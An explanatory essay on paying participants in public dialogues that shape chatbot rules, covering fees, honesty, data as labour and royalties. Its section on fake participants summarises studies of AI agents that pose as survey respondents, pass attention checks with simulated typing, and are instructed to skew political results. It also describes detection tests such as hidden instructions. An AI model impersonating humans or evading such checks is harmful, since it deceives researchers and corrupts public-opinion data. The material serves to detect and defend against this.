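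Not all citizens' assemblies pay their members. Climate Assembly UK gave its members £150 per weekend in 2020, while Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 covered only expenses. Comparing the two can't isolate the effect of payment, because the countries, topics and recruitment methods also differed.

For an American dialogue, the $40 to $70 that generalists receive is a sensible minimum, because a carer who explains how a chatbot should talk about her father's medicine knows things that an ordinary grader doesn't. Higher pay could also be justified, since developers pay lawyers several hundred dollars an hour for their judgement. Lawyers get more because they are scarce and have other well-paid work, not because developers learn more from them. But once the fee is high enough for people to take part without losing money, spending more on recruitment or a second round of discussion would probably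 improve the results more than paying participants another $50 an hour.

### Does payment buy agreement?

Paid participants may say what they think the payer wants to hear. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in PRISM, which paid people to take part but did not ensure that their ratings were honest. Some participants may have rated an offensive model highly because continuing the conversation with it would be more entertaining.

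The terms of payment probably matter more than the amount. If participants hope for another invitation, even a small fee gives them a reason to please the organisers. They have less reason if they know beforehand that they will be paid in full whatever they say, even if they leave early. An independent organisation can handle the payments and keep participants' names from the developer. In STELA, participants appeared on video but used two letters instead of a name.

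High pay may also make it hard to refuse to take part. Someone who urgently needs $150 might sit through a discussion of racist language that they would otherwise avoid. Reducing the fee would protect this person only by taking away money they need. It is better to describe the content clearly in the invitation, let people skip questions, as STELA's survey did, and pay those who stop early.

Some paid participants will come only for the money, and they may do as little as possible. But unpaid discussions over-represent people who have free time, a strong interest in the subject or an employer who pays them for the day. A parent who spends $20 an hour on childcare loses $40 by joining a two-hour unpaid discussion. Those who come only for the money may also be the people with no particular interest in AI, whose opinions organisers otherwise struggle to get.

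The concern about money is stronger when people can lie to qualify. For example, it is easy to join a purposive sample of people who care for elderly parents by falsely claiming to be a carer. Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of survey data, says in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that payment motivates people to take part even when they don't meet the criteria. Organisers can make lying harder by leaving the criteria out of the advert, or by recruiting partly through local organisations.

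### Fake participants and AI-written answers

A participant may also be an AI. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent built from an OpenAI model and a prompt of about 500 words. It had an invented age, education and income, a memory of its earlier answers, and simulated typing that entered one key at a time with plausible mistakes. The AI respondent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch respondents who aren't reading.

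Someone could also instruct the AI respondent to distort results. When told to favour the Republican Party, it still claimed to support the same party as before, but its support for a Republican presidential candidate rose from 38% to 97%. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate was ahead in the final national polls of 2024.

Votes on rules for a chatbot are at least as exposed to fake participants as polls are, because each statement may receive far fewer votes than a poll receives responses. If 70 of 100 people agree with a statement, ten fake participants can raise its support from 70% to 73% (80 of 110), which could be enough to get a rule past a cut-off. A campaign group or a company whose products the rule affects would have a motive to do this.

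Westwood showed that this can happen but did not measure how often it does. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI that can finish one survey may still fail to keep an account on a survey platform, where the company checks identities and watches for suspicious patterns over time. They also object that Westwood withheld the code and that critics confuse autonomous AI respondents with people who get help from a chatbot. One member of Rothschild and Barari's team works for Prolific, the platform PRISM used, and another has advised the company.

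Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide the best estimate so far in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave 12 tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, and kept the five that nearly all the people passed and many agents failed. One test looked for unnatural typing, and another hid instructions in transparent text that only an AI would read. The researchers then surveyed respondents on seven platforms. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. The figure was 6% on Prolific, between 9% and 20% on five other platforms, and 41% on Mechanical Turk.

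A study funded by Prolific found a similar pattern but lower rates. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that was probably not written by a human, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The study covered only participants with high approval ratings, and Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't test the detection tool. But both studies suggest that the choice of platform matters a great deal, and that fake participants haven't overwhelmed the better platforms.

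Fake answers could be particularly harmful in research about AI. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the tests found it much more acceptable than those who passed. As a result, the average rating on Mechanical Turk was well above the average among people tested in person, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed suspected AI responses. A developer who used the uncorrected data would have mistaken the opinions of AI systems for public opinion.

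Real people also get help from chatbots. In a pilot on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*). Copying doesn't prove AI use, but one answer contained the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Some people may only want a translation or better grammar, but AI-written answers tend to resemble each other, which hides the disagreements organisers are looking for.

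PRISM asked participants not to use AI and warned that those who did wouldn't be paid. Two of its researchers later checked 100 pieces of text and judged none to be AI-written. That was in late 2023, when fewer people used chatbots, and human readers are now much less likely to notice AI-written text.

### Does live conversation keep fakes out?

Rilla and colleagues consider supervised video sessions the best form of verification, but the sessions require far more staff than an online survey. A moderator can see who is speaking, interrupt, and ask for an example from the person's own life, which a script that fills in forms can't provide.

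This protection covers only the live part of a programme. STELA's participants completed their first survey alone, and an AI could have written those answers. The follow-up ratings a month later would carry the same risk. Interactive text discussions and typed interviews with an AI also offer little protection, because participants can paste each question into a chatbot. Even on video, someone can read an answer from another window or pretend to belong to the community. Realistic AI video may eventually make a visible face weaker evidence that a participant is real.

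Higher pay makes deception more attractive. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues invited a specialist to build an AI agent with full knowledge of their tests. The final version escaped detection every time, but it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. People took 8.2 minutes to complete the same survey. If the agent's cost rises in proportion to a task's length, it comes to:

$6.23 × 60 / 8.2 ≈ $46 per hour of human work

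Such an agent would lose money at PRISM's £9 an hour but make a profit at $75 an hour. The specialist could also practise on the actual survey, which most cheats can't do. AI is getting cheaper, so organisers who pay well can't rely on the cost of cheating to prevent it.

Organisers can verify identity on a short call before the session and ask important questions aloud. For written follow-ups, they could block pasting and ask people to refer to something specific from the discussion. However, strict checks may discourage people with good reasons to protect their identity, such as undocumented immigrants, and can make honest participants suspect each other. A local organisation that already knows its members may be able to confirm that they are real without giving the developer their names.

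### Is data labour?

*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) argues that all the data behind a model is a form of work, which would further strengthen the case for paying participants. Companies usually treat data as capital, a by-product of people's online activity that belongs to whoever collects it. If people were paid for their data as labour, they would share in the income from AI and have a reason to supply better data. The paper identifies the market power of large technology companies as an obstacle, because one person has little hope of negotiating with them, and suggests that data workers form unions to counter it.

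Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimate what the unpaid work would cost. They ask how much a developer would have to pay people to write a body of text as large as the one it used. They assume that people write 30 words a minute without stopping to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries:

cost = number of words / (30 × 60) × $3.85

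Paying people to write a trillion words would cost about $2.1 billion. For 64 models released between 2016 and 2024, writing the training data would generally have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. It would have cost 300 times as much for GPT-4 and 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3.

These assumptions are deliberately low. Under them, writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, whereas producing its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing. Even with these assumptions, the bill would have been more than a tenth of annual revenue for eight of the ten developers examined, and more than a full year's revenue for three of them.

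The estimate shows how much work went into the data, but it doesn't establish what developers owe. Most writers had reasons for writing other than training models, and many had already been paid or had got what they wanted from writing. A developer who had to pay for every word would also have used less text. Kandpal and Raffel ignore the quality of the text, although a page of a textbook may be far more useful than a page of spam.

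Paying people for web text is also difficult in practice, because web pages rarely identify their authors in a form that a payment system could use. Some publishers and platforms, including Reddit, have sold licences to AI developers, but most people whose text developers use still receive nothing.

These difficulties don't apply to a commissioned dialogue, because participants do the work at the developer's request, the organisers know who they are, and the amounts are small. STELA's sessions lasted 12 hours in total, so at 150 words a minute they contained at most 108,000 words. The participants' $6,600 comes to about six cents a word, which is nearly 30 times Kandpal and Raffel's rate but was still a trivial sum for Google. A company can afford to pay 44 people it invited to a meeting, even if it can plausibly say that it can't afford to pay everyone on the internet.

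### Royalties and community ownership

An hourly wage pays for participants' time but gives them no share of what a developer later earns. Kirk and colleagues describe participation in their own project, PRISM, as fairly paid work but also as "thin", because people who supply feedback don't usually share in the profits and can't decide how companies use their feedback.

Karya, a non-profit data company in India, combines a wage with royalties. In 2023 it paid workers, many of them in rural areas, at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the minimum wage, to record speech and do other tasks in Indian languages. When Karya resells a dataset, the workers who produced it receive part of the proceeds. Royalties suit recordings because several customers may want to buy them and Karya knows who made each one.

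Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, put control of the data ahead of income. In 2018 about 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours of speech in te reo Māori within ten days, and Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition for the language. It holds the data on the community's behalf and has declined to give them to large technology companies. Its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship, and is meant to ensure that any use benefits Māori.

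| Arrangement | What participants gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One-off fee | A certain sum, paid soon | Nothing more if the data prove valuable |
| Royalties | A share of later sales | Uncertain income, and someone must track every sale |
| Community ownership | A say over who uses the data and for what | Needs a trusted institution to decide and enforce the terms |

Royalties are harder to apply to rules. Once a developer publishes a rule against making assumptions about the user, anyone can copy it for free. Nobody can easily work out how much of a chatbot's revenue is due to one principle among dozens, either. Transcripts are better suited to royalties because other developers could use them to write new rules or test their models. Suppose three developers each pay $5,000 for the transcripts in the sample budget, and half of the money goes to the 48 participants. Each participant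 would receive about $156, nearly as much as the original fee of $187.50. But if nobody buys the transcripts, participants would get no royalties, so royalties should be paid in addition to the fee.

Selling transcripts also increases the risk to privacy, since people may be recognisable from what they say even with their names removed. Participants would need to consent separately to resale and be able to refuse without losing the fee.

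Community ownership needs someone to act as owner. Te Hiku was already an established broadcaster serving Māori, and a local carers' association might be able to do the same for its members. No organisation could credibly own data on behalf of all American women, one of the groups in STELA. In such cases the participants themselves could decide how the data is used, for example by electing a few representatives to approve or refuse new uses. The organisers would have to pay them for that work too.
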